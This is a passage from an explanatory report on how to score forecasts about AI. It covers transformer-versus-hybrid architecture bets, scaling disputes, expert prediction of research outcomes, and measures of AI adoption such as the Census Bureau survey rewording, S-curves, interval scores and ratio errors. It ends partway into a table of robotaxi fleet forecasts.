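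Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, had to decide how much the results of her near-term forecasts should change her long-range ones. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, she wrote that her January 2026 forecasts for software already seemed much too conservative a month later. In August, on her blog Planned Obsolescence (2026), she reviewed ten other predictions for the year, five that she had thought about 80% likely and five about 20%. She judged that AI had clearly or probably achieved three of the likelier ones, including solving the hardest problem at the 2026 mathematics olympiad, but that it was not close to organising a wedding for 100 guests. Overall, she thought milestones were arriving 30% to 50% faster than she had expected.

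Even so, Cotra did not think she should automatically raise her probabilities for the most extreme milestones. She had chosen the ten tasks partly because they were easy to specify, and such tasks also tend to be easier for AI. The results show that she underestimated how fast AI would improve at that sort of task, but not whether it is improving as quickly at messier work.

To separate D from E, an evaluator needs questions on which they disagree now. METR's November update included some tasks that require judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models designed new AI evaluations and METR's staff considered none of them useful. Suppose D gives a 70% chance that the staff will find at least one such evaluation useful by the end of 2027, and E gives 20%. A "yes" would favour D by 3.5 to 1, and a "no" would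 favour E by about 2.7 to 1.

The Forecasting Research Institute worked with 22 people who disagreed about AI. One group put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and the other at 0.12%. Together, the groups looked for questions that would resolve by 2030 and whose answers they expected to change their minds the most. In this exercise, forecasters say how a near-term result would affect their long-range forecast before they know the result, when they have less reason to explain it away.

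## Testing forecasts about which technical approach will work

Many disagreements about when AGI will arrive are really about which methods will work. Some people expect larger versions of today's language models to reach AGI, and others expect progress to stall until someone invents a new method. Slogans such as "scaling works" or "language models are a dead end" can each stand for several forecasts, and a result that refutes one may not refute the others.

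### Four claims about the same approach

The *transformer* is the neural network design behind most language models since 2017. It relies on *attention*, an operation that compares each piece of a text with all the earlier pieces. Someone who expresses confidence in transformers could be making any of four claims.

| Claim | Useful evidence | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Transformers will suffice for AGI | Scaling trends, as developers add computing power and data | A plateau despite far greater resources, or a proof that transformers can't do part of the job |
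| AGI needs transformers | Theoretical limits on other designs | One AGI that works without them |
| Transformers will lead the field on a given date | Small trials of rival designs, and the labs' plans | A rival in first place on that date |
| Transformers will account for most of the gain in a given period | Comparisons that change one ingredient at a time | A comparison in which most of the gain remains without them |

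A single transformer that met LEAP's definition of AGI would prove that transformers are sufficient. Repeated failures would not disprove this, because a later transformer might still succeed. A single AGI of another kind would disprove the claim that transformers are necessary, but no number of successful transformers would prove it.

Scaling trends are good evidence about the next model and weaker evidence about AGI. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, by its chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, tracks *pretraining loss*, which measures how badly a model predicts unseen text before developers train it further. GPT-3.5, with a loss of about 0.99, could hold a fluent conversation. GPT-4, at about 0.91, could reason usefully step by step, and models below 0.8 have produced major results in mathematics and cybersecurity. Pachocki stresses that nobody could have told in advance which abilities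 would appear at which loss, so even a correct 2022 forecast of the whole curve would not have shown what the models could do.

Theoretical limits are firmer evidence but apply more narrowly. *Olmo Hybrid* (Merrill, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviews proofs that transformers can't reliably track a state that changes many times, such as the position of a ball under shuffled cups. Recurrent networks, which read a text in order and carry a memory of fixed size, can do this but struggle to copy or recall long passages. These proofs apply to what the network computes by itself. A model that writes out its intermediate steps or runs a program may avoid these limits, so the proofs rarely refute a claim about a whole AI system.

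Small trials have been poor at predicting which design will lead. The pseudonymous writer Gwern collected dozens of proposed replacements for standard attention and concluded that, as of mid-2023, none had replaced ordinary transformers outside a few niches. Gwern also cites a study that retested many modifications and found smaller gains than their inventors had reported.

Merrill and colleagues provide more convincing evidence from a controlled comparison at a larger scale. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model that closely matched Olmo 3, an existing transformer, except that recurrent layers replaced three quarters of the attention layers. This *hybrid* reached the transformer's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic subjects, after training on 49% fewer tokens (words or pieces of words), and reached the same loss on web text after training on 35% fewer.

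Some of the results reflect two changes at once. On a test with texts of 64,000 tokens, the hybrid scored 85.0 and the transformer 70.9, but Merrill and colleagues had also used a different method to extend the hybrid to long texts. With the transformer's method, the hybrid scored 76.9, so the new architecture alone accounts for 6.0 points of the 14.1-point gap.

### Claims that no result can settle

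The forecast "Transformers will eventually reach AGI" has no deadline, so it can't be proven wrong on any particular day. "Something more is needed" is too easy to confirm, because every new system differs from the last and the forecaster can always name one of the differences as the missing ingredient. One question on Manifold is whether AGI will arrive without any "fundamentally new architectural paradigm or technological breakthrough" beyond transformers. That wording leaves a judge to decide whether training a model to reason at length was a breakthrough or a refinement. A judge would similarly have to decide what counts as the "next big thing" in AI that Rodney Brooks predicted.

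The forecaster can make "something more" testable by listing in advance everything that counts as existing technology, for example "a transformer that learns from text and from reinforcement learning, uses software tools, and doesn't learn after its release". *Reinforcement learning* here means rewarding the model for successful answers or actions.

A forecast that an approach will "eventually" work needs a date and a probability before anyone can score it. *What AI can currently do is not the story* (Erdil, 2025) shows one way to get them. Erdil starts from the human brain, which proves that about 10²⁴ operations of training, a human lifetime's worth of data and a good enough learning algorithm are sufficient for human-level performance. Developers have the computing power and, for most tasks, the data, but they lack the algorithm. The claim that a good enough algorithm will suffice can't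 be refuted on its own. Erdil then assumes that the computing power needed to find one is equally likely to fall in any order of magnitude between what the world has already used and 10⁴⁵ operations, an upper limit on what evolution could have used. If the cumulative total grows a thousandfold by 2030, the chance of finding the algorithm by then is about 20%. He halves this to 10% in case the model is wrong, then says the true figure should be significantly higher because developers can substitute one kind of computing for another. The assumptions are rough, but a forecaster who adopts the 10% figure can be scored in 2030.

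### The Frankle–Rush wager

The best-known dated forecast about AI architecture is a bet between two computer scientists, Jonathan Frankle and Sasha Rush. Manifold's *Is attention all you need?* reproduces their proposition, which is that on January 1, 2027, a "Transformer-like model" will still have the best results on most natural language processing benchmarks. Frankle is betting for it and Rush against it. The bet is about which approach leads on that date, so Frankle can win even if transformers never reach AGI.

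Rush explained his side of the bet to Chris Potts in an October 2022 podcast episode (Potts, 2022). He had been impressed by S4, an early "state space" model that works more like a recurrent network. He had also prepared a talk on how transformers had changed in five years and concluded that nothing important about their core had changed. He told Potts, "I think I'm going to lose this bet," although he wanted to believe that a researcher with a small budget could still invent something radically different.

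Two forecasting platforms have followed the bet. The users will_aldred and elifland opened the Metaculus version, *Will transformer models be the state-of-the-art…?*, in May 2024.

| Date | Platform | Probability that transformers lead |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Metaculus, 13 forecasters | 72% |
| August 2025 | Manifold | 56% |
| November 2025 | Metaculus, 19 forecasters | 98% |
| April 2026 | Manifold | 64% |

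If Frankle wins, the last Metaculus forecast gets a Brier score of 0.0004 and the last Manifold forecast 0.13, but the likelihood ratio is only 1.5 to 1 in favour of Metaculus. If Rush wins, the ratio is 18 to 1 in favour of Manifold. The comparison is imperfect because the forecasts date from different months and the questions are worded differently. The Metaculus question refers to "transformer models" and the Manifold question to a "Transformer-like model". Manifold's wording should be easier to satisfy, yet its forecast gives the lower probability. Manifold's traders use play money, and few may have wanted to commit it until 2027 to correct the price.

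### Does a hybrid count as a transformer?

A trader on Manifold asked about hybrids, and others asked about *mixtures of experts*, which route each token to a few specialised parts of a network. One trader reported asking Rush, who said a mixture of experts counts as a transformer as long as the experts are transformers. When Potts asked about diffusion models, which start from noise and refine it into an output, Rush said he and Frankle would have to work that out.

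Hybrids matter more because several developers now build them. Merrill and colleagues list Nemotron-H, Kimi Linear and Qwen 3.5, among others. A hybrid with three recurrent layers for every attention layer may or may not count as a transformer, depending on the rule used to classify it.

| Rule | Result for the hybrid |
|---|---|
| The model is "Transformer-like" (the wager) | Probably yes, since it keeps some attention and most of the surrounding design |
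| Attention layers, including "linear attention", do most of the mixing of information between tokens (Manifold's *Will the first AGI be a transformer model?*) | Yes if the recurrent layers count as linear attention, and probably no otherwise |
| The model is recognisable as a transformer with modifications (Manifold's *Will Transformer based architectures still be SOTA for language modelling by 2026?*) | Probably yes |

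The second rule still leaves room for dispute over where linear attention ends and recurrence begins, even though it looks the most precise. Linear attention and recurrent layers are so closely related mathematically that a 2020 paper was titled *Transformers are RNNs* (recurrent neural networks). Merrill and colleagues nevertheless distinguish their recurrent layers from linear attention, because theirs can track changing states and linear attention can't. The third rule relies on a judge's discretion but settles close calls in favor of the transformer.

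In early December 2026, with less than four weeks left, Frankle is very likely to win the bet. *Debunking claims about subquadratic attention* reports that no frontier model uses text diffusion or a pure version of Mamba, a successor to S4. The leading companies don't publish their full designs, so one of them could have a mostly recurrent model. But a hybrid would probably still count as "Transformer-like", so Rush would win only if a company unexpectedly disclosed such a model and the terms were read strictly enough to exclude it.

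The yes-or-no wager has no category for a design that adds to the transformer without replacing it. Tri Dao, one of Mamba's inventors, told Imbue (2024) in February 2024 that he hoped the alternatives he was working on "would have a shot" within two to three years at augmenting the transformer in some settings, though not at replacing it. Hybrids fit this description well and appeared within that period, but "a shot" is too vague to score as a probability.

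### Would Frankle's win show that attention is best?

Rush predicted that he would lose his bet because training a very large model takes years of planning, so companies avoid risky changes, and because manufacturers build hardware to suit transformers, which already work, making other designs harder to try. He didn't say that attention was the best possible method. He said the bet was as much about the sociology of science as about language processing. Traders on Manifold reasoned similarly. One doubted that labs would spend the money for a large training run on a new architecture, and another sold a bet against transformers after deciding that researchers would turn from architecture to reinforcement learning.

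Suppose one person thinks attention is technically best and gives Frankle a 95% chance of winning, while another thinks money and hardware keep it dominant and gives him 90%. If he wins, the result favours the first person's view by only 1.06 to 1. A comparison on equal budgets would distinguish the two views better. Suppose the first person gives a 20% chance that a hybrid can match a transformer with at least a quarter less training text, and the second gives 60%. The Olmo result then favours the second person's view by 3 to 1.

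That result doesn't show that models can do without attention, since the hybrid still uses some. Ai2, the institute that built both models, found that the hybrid's advantage was greatest on words that carry meaning, such as nouns and verbs. The advantage almost disappeared where the text repeated an earlier phrase word for word, which is where attention is strong. The comparison also stops at 7 billion parameters. Merrill and colleagues acknowledge that researchers don't yet agree whether the benefits justify the cost and risk of switching.

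### Scoring rival views on the same observation

To score mechanism forecasts, the holders of rival views choose an observation due soon and each write down a probability for it. Once the result is in, the evaluator calculates the likelihood ratio. If one side gave the result a probability of 0.7 and the other gave it 0.3, and it occurred, the ratio is 0.7 ÷ 0.3, or about 2.3, in favour of the first side. If it had not occurred, the ratio would have been about 2.3 in favour of the second.

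Two such results give 2.3 × 2.3 = 5.4 if they are independent under each view. If they aren't, the second ratio has to use the probabilities each side would give after learning the first result. Suppose the results are one model's scores on two mathematics tests. After a high score on one, both sides might give 0.9 to a high score on the other. The second ratio is then 1, and the product stays at 2.3. The evaluator also has to include every observation the two sides agreed to use, or the product will mostly reflect which results somebody chose to mention.

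LEAP asked experts how likely AI was to solve a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. According to Sarma and colleagues, a quarter of the experts gave an 81% chance, and another quarter gave only 30%. The 2026 proof of the Riemann hypothesis favours the first figure over the second by 2.7 to 1. This is evidence about who understood AI's progress in mathematics, but it is evidence about scaling only if the optimists based their forecasts on scaling, and the survey figures don't show their reasons.

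A broad view such as "scaling will suffice" doesn't imply any one probability for next year's results. Two of its supporters might give the same observation probabilities of 0.9 and 0.5. The ratio of two forecasters' probabilities therefore compares their particular versions of the views they hold, and a bad result for one supporter may be only weak evidence about the others.

### When the condition fails

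Manifold's question about whether the first AGI will be a transformer is conditional on AGI arriving by 2049. Traders had put the probability at 51%, but if AGI hasn't arrived by then, none of their forecasts will be scored, including those of any traders who expected it to take longer.

An evaluator can keep some of the information by also asking for the probability of the condition. Suppose forecaster J gives a 50% chance of AGI by the end of 2035 and, if that happens, a 90% chance that the AGI will be a transformer. Forecaster K gives 20% for both probabilities.

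| By the end of 2035 | J | K | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI that is a transformer | 0.45 | 0.04 | 11 to 1 for J |
| AGI of another kind | 0.05 | 0.16 | 3.2 to 1 for K |
| No AGI | 0.50 | 0.80 | 1.6 to 1 for K |

The 1.6 in the last row comes entirely from the date forecast. K may have been right to doubt transformers, but nothing that has happened so far could show it. If AGI arrives and is not a transformer, K wins by 8 to 1 on the mechanism and loses by 2.5 to 1 on the date, which puts K ahead by 3.2 to 1 overall.

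K's conditional probability for transformers should also depend on the deadline. If K thinks a new design would take decades, then an AGI that arrives by 2035 probably came from existing methods, so the probability should be higher with a 2035 deadline than with a 2100 one. The conditional forecast is scored only if AGI arrives by the deadline, and a sceptic who ignores this effect will do badly in those cases.

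Sarma and colleagues recommend conditional questions for a different purpose, such as asking how timelines would change under different levels of investment. Only one level of investment will occur, so at least one of any two forecasts that assume different levels will go unscored. Comparing the two forecasts can also be misleading, because companies would invest more in a new architecture if its early tests went well. A high chance of success "if companies invest" therefore wouldn't show that investment causes success.

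### The dispute over scaling

Earlier forecasters often mistook the leading technique of their day for a permanent requirement. In an influential 2013 study of automation, quoted by Erdil, Carl Frey and Michael Osborne wrote that what computers can do depends on "the ability of a programmer to write a set of procedures or rules". Neural networks that learned from examples refuted the claim that explicit rules are necessary. Economists then began to describe AI as a technology that makes prediction cheaper, which left them unprepared for systems that write and program.

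The current dispute is mostly about whether existing approaches are enough to reach AGI. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) surveyed 475 people, mainly academic researchers, for a March 2025 report, and 76% thought "scaling up current AI approaches" was unlikely or very unlikely to yield AGI. Yann LeCun has called large language models an "off-ramp" on the highway to human-level AI, and Gary Marcus titled a 2022 essay *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall*. On the other side, Sarma and colleagues quote Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, as writing that powerful AI "could come as early as 2026". He expected AI systems that are good at coding and research to help build their successors, which is also the mechanism in *AI 2027*.

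The two camps don't divide neatly by employer. Dubach's *The Last Architecture Designed by Hand* quotes Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, as betting on a new architecture "as big of a gain as transformers were over LSTMs", an older recurrent design. Altman could be right even if transformers suffice, because a better design can exist without being necessary.

The results of 2026 settle less of this than either side might like.

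- **The AAAI respondents** made a claim about AGI without a date, so it remains open. "Current approaches" is also unclear. If it meant the methods of early 2025, it included reinforcement learning for reasoning. Some respondents may have been thinking only of larger pretrained models.
- **LeCun's** conclusion about human-level AI is open too, but one of his reasons is testable now. Sarma and colleagues report him as saying that language models lack the capacity to plan. Models that complete software tasks of a day or more are strong evidence against this, at least for software.
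- **Marcus's** wall was a claim about the trend, and it failed. Capabilities rose quickly for years after the essay. His wider argument, that deep learning needs help from symbolic methods, is harder to score. The Riemann proof came from a neural network that wrote in Lean, a symbolic language with its own checker, so both sides can claim it.
- **Amodei's** "could" carries no probability. In January 2026 he predicted models at the level of Nobel laureates across several fields within one to two years, and that period has just over a year left to run.

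None of them gave probabilities for the results of 2026, so an evaluator would have to guess those probabilities to calculate any likelihood ratio.

### What produced the gains?

New data from AI companies allow a better test of the claim that computing power accounts for most of the progress in AI. Sarma and colleagues describe "scaling maximalists" as people who consider better algorithms incidental compared with more computing power. But Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, reports in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth of capabilities in recent years. Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, less than outsiders had usually estimated.

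This is strong evidence against the maximalists' strict claim, but it doesn't support the forecast that deep learning will stall, because the gains came from better deep learning. Kaplan also calls computing power perhaps the most important resource for AI research. Researchers need it to run the experiments that lead to better algorithms, so it may also have caused much of the algorithmic progress.

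Kaplan's comparison of models separates pretraining from what comes after it. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reports the figures in *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*. They are based on Anthropic's internal version of a general capability index.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

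From GPT-4o to o3, the index rose by 22 points while the loss barely changed. Much of that gain came from reinforcement learning (Lorica, *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, 2026). GPT-4.5 had clearly better pretraining than GPT-4o but scored only 10 points higher. *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (Epoch AI, 2026) compared several trend curves by how well they predicted data not used to fit them. It found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures, driven by reasoning models, which is consistent with Lorica's explanation.

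An evaluator can't conclude that reinforcement learning accounts for 22 points and pretraining for 10, because the effect of each may depend on the other. Suppose better pretraining alone would add 10 points to a model's score, reinforcement learning alone would add 20, and both together would add 50. If the evaluator counts reinforcement learning first, it accounts for 20 of the 50 points, or 40%. If the evaluator counts it second, it accounts for 40 points, or 80%. Whether it produced "most of the gain" therefore depends on the order, so the forecast has to specify an order or an average of the two, which is 60% here. Pachocki's account suggests that such interactions do occur. He says that GPT-4's pretraining made step-by-step reasoning useful and that later training drew it out.

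Pretraining loss began falling faster in 2026. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), METR's analysis of OpenAI's data, fits two straight lines to the loss of OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. Raschka (2026) takes OpenAI's data as confirmation of his title, *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*.

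More computing power can't easily explain the change. Under a standard scaling law, each doubling of computing power reduces the loss by a constant fraction. If fivefold annual growth had produced the old slope, the new one would require growth of about 90,000-fold a year (5 to the power of 7.1). But the old slope is a poor baseline. Zvi Mowshowitz observes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that OpenAI's pretraining changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, except in the larger GPT-4.5, and that nearly all its progress in those years came from later training. The company may have found better uses for its money than pretraining. A forecaster who said in 2024 that pretraining gains would stay small would have looked right throughout 2025 and wrong by mid-2026.

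The data have weaknesses. OpenAI measured the loss on a small sample of its own code. Mowshowitz reports that Toby Ord suspects the curve's shape is an artefact of the measurement, though Mowshowitz doubts it. OpenAI may also have changed how its models divide text into tokens, which can affect the loss.

Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits, Warns Of Major Breakthroughs* reports that OpenAI attributes its acceleration mainly to long-term research and investment in computing power, and only partly to automation. This is evidence against a claim that automated AI research produced most of the 2026 gain. It is weaker evidence about 2027, when Pachocki thinks a surge of discoveries from such research is possible.

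### How well can experts pick the winning idea?

If experts could reliably tell which of two ideas would work, their broader views about technical approaches would deserve more trust. Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) tested whether they can in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, using ideas from published papers. They recruited 25 researchers in language processing, five for each of five topics. For each pair of ideas, the researchers read descriptions of the two methods and the benchmarks for comparing them, then predicted which method would win on more of the benchmarks. Together they judged 45 pairs, spending about nine minutes on each judgement.

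| Forecaster | Correct on the 45 pairs |
|---|---|
| Majority vote of five experts | 48.9% |
| Best expert on each topic | 60.0% |
| Fine-tuned GPT-4.1 that could search earlier papers | 64.4% |

The experts' majority was right on 22 pairs, about as many as coin flips would get right. The 60% accuracy of the best expert on each topic doesn't show real skill, because Wen and colleagues chose those experts by scoring the same answers. If five people flipped coins on nine questions, the best of them would average about 69%. The experts tended to agree, which lowers that benchmark, but 60% is still unimpressive.

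The sample is too small to show that experts have no skill. With 45 pairs, the 95% interval is about 34% to 64% for the expert majority's score and about 50% to 78% for the AI system's. The system's results on other questions are stronger evidence of skill. It got 77% right on the full set of 1,585 pairs, each with at least one idea that appeared after the model's training data ended, and 63.6% on a set of unpublished ideas. Leading models of the time, which lacked the special training, did no better than chance.

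In *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026), Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan built a larger set of 11,488 pairs of ideas from public leaderboards. A model with 8 billion parameters got 77.1% right after training on examples, compared with 61.1% for GPT-5 without such training. The main test is less like forecasting because the training and test ideas come from the same years, so they added a set based on results from 2024 onwards in other fields. They report that the model's skill carried over to it.

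In both studies, participants pick a winner without giving a probability, so the results can't show whether experts know when they are guessing. The questions are also much easier in one respect than a forecast about AGI, because the two ideas already exist, somebody has tested both, and the benchmark is known. If experts do little better than chance on such questions, there is no obvious reason to think they know which approach will succeed after another decade of inventions. Even a small controlled trial of two designs is probably better evidence than a panel's opinion of them.

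## Measuring and scoring adoption

A technical approach can outperform every alternative in laboratory tests and still have few users, so adoption forecasts need their own outcome measures. Forecasters use "adoption" to mean at least six different quantities.

| Quantity | What it measures | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Access | How many people could use a tool | Employers buy licences that nobody uses |
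| Any use | How many people have used it at all in some period | One short email counts as much as months of daily work |
| Frequency | How many people use it daily or weekly | A daily user may spend only a minute on it |
| Share of work hours | How much working time involves it | It leaves out work that an AI agent does alone |
| Spending | How much buyers pay | It can fall while use grows, if prices drop |
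| Replacement | How much of the old method people have given up | Few people keep records of what they stopped doing |

### Figures for the same quarter

These quantities differ widely even for one country in one quarter. Semafor's *More US employees are using AI, poll finds* (2026) reports Gallup poll results for the second quarter of 2026. The FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?* covers the same quarter using the Real-Time Population Survey, which asks a national sample of working-age adults about generative AI. The figure for firms comes from the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026).

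| United States, second quarter of 2026 | Share | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Workers who use AI in their jobs at all | 52% | Gallup |
| Workers who say their organisation has adopted AI | 47% | Gallup |
| Workers who used generative AI for work in the past week | 39.2% | Population survey |
| Workers who use AI frequently | 30% | Gallup |
| Firms that used AI in the past two weeks (to May 3) | 19.8% | Census Bureau |
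| Workers who use AI daily | 15% | Gallup |
| Work hours with help from generative AI | 6.3% | Population survey |
| Work hours saved by using it | 2.2% | Population survey |

A forecast that "half of American workers will be using AI by mid-2026" comes true if any use counts, but fails if only weekly or daily use counts.

Access is higher still. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, a note from the Federal Reserve (Allen, 2026), reports a November 2025 survey of executives which implies that 78% of the labour force works at firms that have adopted AI. The Census Bureau's figure for December was 18% of firms. Allen thinks the biggest reason for the gap is probably that the surveys sample and count different things. Firms with 250 or more employees make up 0.9% of US firms but employ 56% of workers, and they use AI the most.

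This explanation probably covers only part of the gap. According to *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, weighting the bureau's survey answers by employment raises the figure from 18% to 32%. That accounts for 14 of the 60 points between the two surveys. Most of the rest probably comes from how the questions are worded and who answers them. Allen notes that senior leaders may now feel pressure to report that their firms use AI.

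Unrepresentative samples can produce even higher numbers. The Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026) reports that 86% of small businesses in a Goldman Sachs survey used AI, but every business surveyed had been through the bank's own training programme. The Census Bureau finds that less than 20% of US firms with four or fewer employees use AI. Even in the Goldman Sachs survey, only 15% had fully integrated AI into their core operations.

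Use among workers is similarly wide but shallow. The St. Louis Fed's *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026) finds that AI is used by at least a fifth of workers in more than 80% of occupations, but by at least half in only 40% of occupations and for less than 3% of tasks.

Replacement is the hardest quantity to measure, and most of the evidence is self-reported. *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (Kemp, 2026) reports that frequent users told Gallup they had spent less time searching and writing since they started using AI, but that most noticed no change in collaboration or mental effort.

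### The Census Bureau changes its question

The Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey is the usual source for forecasts about US firms, because it comes out every two weeks and gets about 20,000 responses each time. From September 2023 the bureau asked whether a business had used AI in the last two weeks "in producing goods or services". In November 2025 it replaced that phrase with "in any of its business functions".

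EIG, a think tank, reports that 4.6% of firms answered yes in early 2024 and 10% in September 2025 under the old wording, and 17.3% in November 2025 under the new one. Very little of the rise from 10% to 17.3% can be real growth. Poleg, in *Business AI adoption accelerated before the survey changed*, fits a trend of 4.4 percentage points a year to the last year or so of the old series. Two months at that rate would account for about 0.7 of the 7.3 points.

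The old wording left out most of what firms do with AI. The St. Louis Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms* (2026) reports that in the European Union's equivalent survey, only about 21% of the firms that use AI use it in production, while 35% use it in marketing and sales. Ramp's *The Census Bureau was undercounting business AI adoption* says that a software company might not know how to answer a question about "goods and services". Ramp sells payment services to businesses and has an interest in the subject, but the bureau gave similar reasons for changing the wording.

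In November 2025, just before the new figures came out, The Economist used the old question to estimate that the employment-weighted share of Americans using AI at work had fallen by a percentage point to 11%. The article, which Mint republished as *Investors expect AI use to soar. That's not happening*, called demand "surprisingly flimsy". Under the new wording, the employment-weighted figure is the 32% above. Weighting by employment also counts everyone at a firm that uses AI, including people who never use it, so the 11% didn't measure the share of people using AI.

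The rewording doesn't explain the one-point fall, because both figures came from the old question. But over a longer period, Poleg finds that growth on the same question sped up, from 1.2 points a year before August 2024 to 4.4 points a year after. Poleg chose that date because it fit the data best, so the exact numbers are tentative.

### Resolving a forecast made under the old wording

Suppose a forecaster predicted in mid-2025 that the Census Bureau's survey would show at least 15% of US firms using AI in early May 2026. The published figure for that date is 19.8%, but it comes from a different question than the one the bureau was asking when the forecast was made. To score the forecast, an evaluator has to estimate how firms would have answered the original question.

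| Method | Calculation | Estimate for May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the ratio between the two wordings | 19.8 × 10 ÷ 17.3 | 11.4% |
| Keep the difference between them | 19.8 − 7.3 | 12.5% |
| Extend the old trend from October 2025 | 10 + 4.4 × 0.58 | 12.6% |

All three estimates are well below 15%, so the forecast failed. A forecast of 9% would have succeeded, because the old series had already passed 9% and the new one has risen since. The estimates fall on both sides of 12%, so for that threshold the evaluator should declare the question void instead of choosing a method after seeing which answer it gives. If the deadline was before November 2025, the old figures are enough to score the forecast.

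A forecaster who wrote "US businesses using AI" without naming a survey can reasonably ask to be scored using the new wording, which fits that phrase better.

The ratio between the wordings also varies by industry. Allen reports that the new wording raised the figure by 47% for professional services and 159% for manufacturing, so the national ratio would badly distort a forecast about factories. Ratios from other countries are no more reliable. In Europe, the share of firms using AI for any purpose averages five times the share using it in production. When St. Louis Fed researchers applied the European pattern to the US figure for October 2025, they got 45.4%, more than twice what the new question found. They suspect that firms report more AI use when shown a list of eight specific technologies, as in the European survey.

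The question may change again. Learn Laws' *Census Bureau Seeks Public Input on Expanded Business Survey* (2026) describes further revisions the bureau proposed in September. A forecast for 2027 should include the current wording in its resolution criterion, along with how it will be resolved if that wording changes.

### Firms' forecasts of their own AI use

The bureau also asks firms whether they expect to be using AI in six months, which gives it thousands of firm-level adoption forecasts. *AI Expectations and Outcomes*, by Highfill and Samuels, compares these answers with later use. Adoption at first grew more slowly than firms expected, then briefly faster, and recently at about the expected rate. TechInformed reports that in the third quarter of 2023, firms' answers implied that the share using AI would grow by more than 25% in six months, but it grew by 14%. It also reports that in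 the fourth quarter of 2025, just over 20% of firms expected to be using AI within six months, and just over 21% were using it in the second quarter of 2026.

*Evaluating Predictions of AI Use and Actual Use*, from the U.S. Bureau of Economic Analysis, found that firms' predictions were on average within 2 percentage points of actual use, though accuracy varied greatly by industry. This is less impressive given that, on Poleg's trends, predicting no change would have missed the national figure by 0.6 points after six months in the slow period and by 2.2 points in the fast one. Firms that answered in the summer of 2025 also made their predictions under one wording and reported their actual use under the other. Evaluators have to drop those pairs, or the rewording will look like a sudden rise in adoption that firms failed to predict.

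### S-curves and the unknown ceiling

Six months is too short for the shape of the adoption curve to matter much. Over several years, the share of people using a new technology tends to follow an S-curve, which rises slowly, then quickly, then slowly again as it approaches a ceiling. The usual formula is the *logistic curve*:

share at time *t* = *K* / (1 + *A*e^(−*rt*)), with *A* = (*K* − *y*₀) / *y*₀

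Here *K* is the ceiling, *y*₀ is the share at the start and *r* sets the speed. Suppose 2% of firms use a tool in year 0 and 4% in year 1. With a ceiling of 30%, *A* is 14 and *r* has to be 0.77 for the curve to reach 4% in year 1. With a ceiling of 90%, *A* is 44 and *r* is 0.72. Both curves fit the two observations perfectly.

| Year | Ceiling of 30% | Ceiling of 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 2% |
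| 1 | 4% | 4% |
| 2 | 7.5% | 7.8% |
| 3 | 12.5% | 14.7% |
| 4 | 18% | 26% |
| 5 | 23% | 40% |
| 10 | 30% | 87% |

A third year of data hardly helps. If the true figure for year 1 was 3.9% instead of 4%, the curve with the 90% ceiling passes through 7.5% in year 2, as does the curve with the 30% ceiling. Few surveys can measure a share to within a tenth of a point. The curves separate clearly only when growth on the lower one starts to slow, at around half its ceiling, or 15% in this example.

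A forecaster who predicts 40% in year 5 is therefore assuming a ceiling that the early data can't support. Evidence for that ceiling has to come from elsewhere, such as how many firms have work the tool could do, or how far similar tools eventually spread.

### Scoring shares and multiples

Forecasts of a share should include a range or a full distribution. Evaluators can score a range with the *interval score*, which Gneiting and Raftery describe. For an 80% interval, the score is the width plus ten times the distance by which the outcome falls outside the interval, and lower is better. Suppose one forecaster's 80% interval runs from 12% to 25% and another's from 5% to 50%. If the outcome is 20%, they score 13 and 45. If it is 35%, the first scores 13 + 10 × 10 = 113 and the second still scores 45.

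A full distribution is better when the forecaster sees two distinct possibilities. Someone who finds the two ceilings equally likely should put half the probability on a year-5 share of 23% and half on 40%. The CRPS works for shares as well as dates, with scores here in percentage points. The split forecast scores 4.25 whichever curve is right. A single forecast of 31.5%, halfway between the two, scores 8.5 in either case.

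Fleets, trips and revenue can grow by multiples, so a plain difference is a poor measure of error. Suppose a company ends up with 2,000 robotaxis, after one analyst predicted 20,000 and another predicted 200. Both were wrong by a factor of ten, but the plain errors are 18,000 and 1,800. Even a forecast of zero would have missed by only 2,000. The *ratio error* treats the two analysts equally:

ratio error = |ln(forecast ÷ outcome)|

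Both forecasts have a ratio error of ln 10, or about 2.30. Dividing by ln 2 converts this to 3.3 doublings, which is easier to picture. Forecasters minimize their expected ratio error by reporting their median. The ratio error is undefined when the outcome is zero, so a yes-or-no question with a threshold works better in that case.

Every adoption forecast also needs baselines. One baseline, "the trend continues", can mean adding the same amount each year or growing by the same percentage. These two versions soon diverge, so the evaluator has to choose one in advance or report both.

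### Robotaxi fleets

Companies have made unusually specific promises about robotaxis, and several deadlines have passed.

| Forecast | Deadline | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| John Zimmer, Lyft's president, September 2016: self-driving fleets will "account for the majority of Lyft rides within 5 years" | September 2021 | Human drivers still provided nearly all rides, and Lyft sold its self-driving unit that year |
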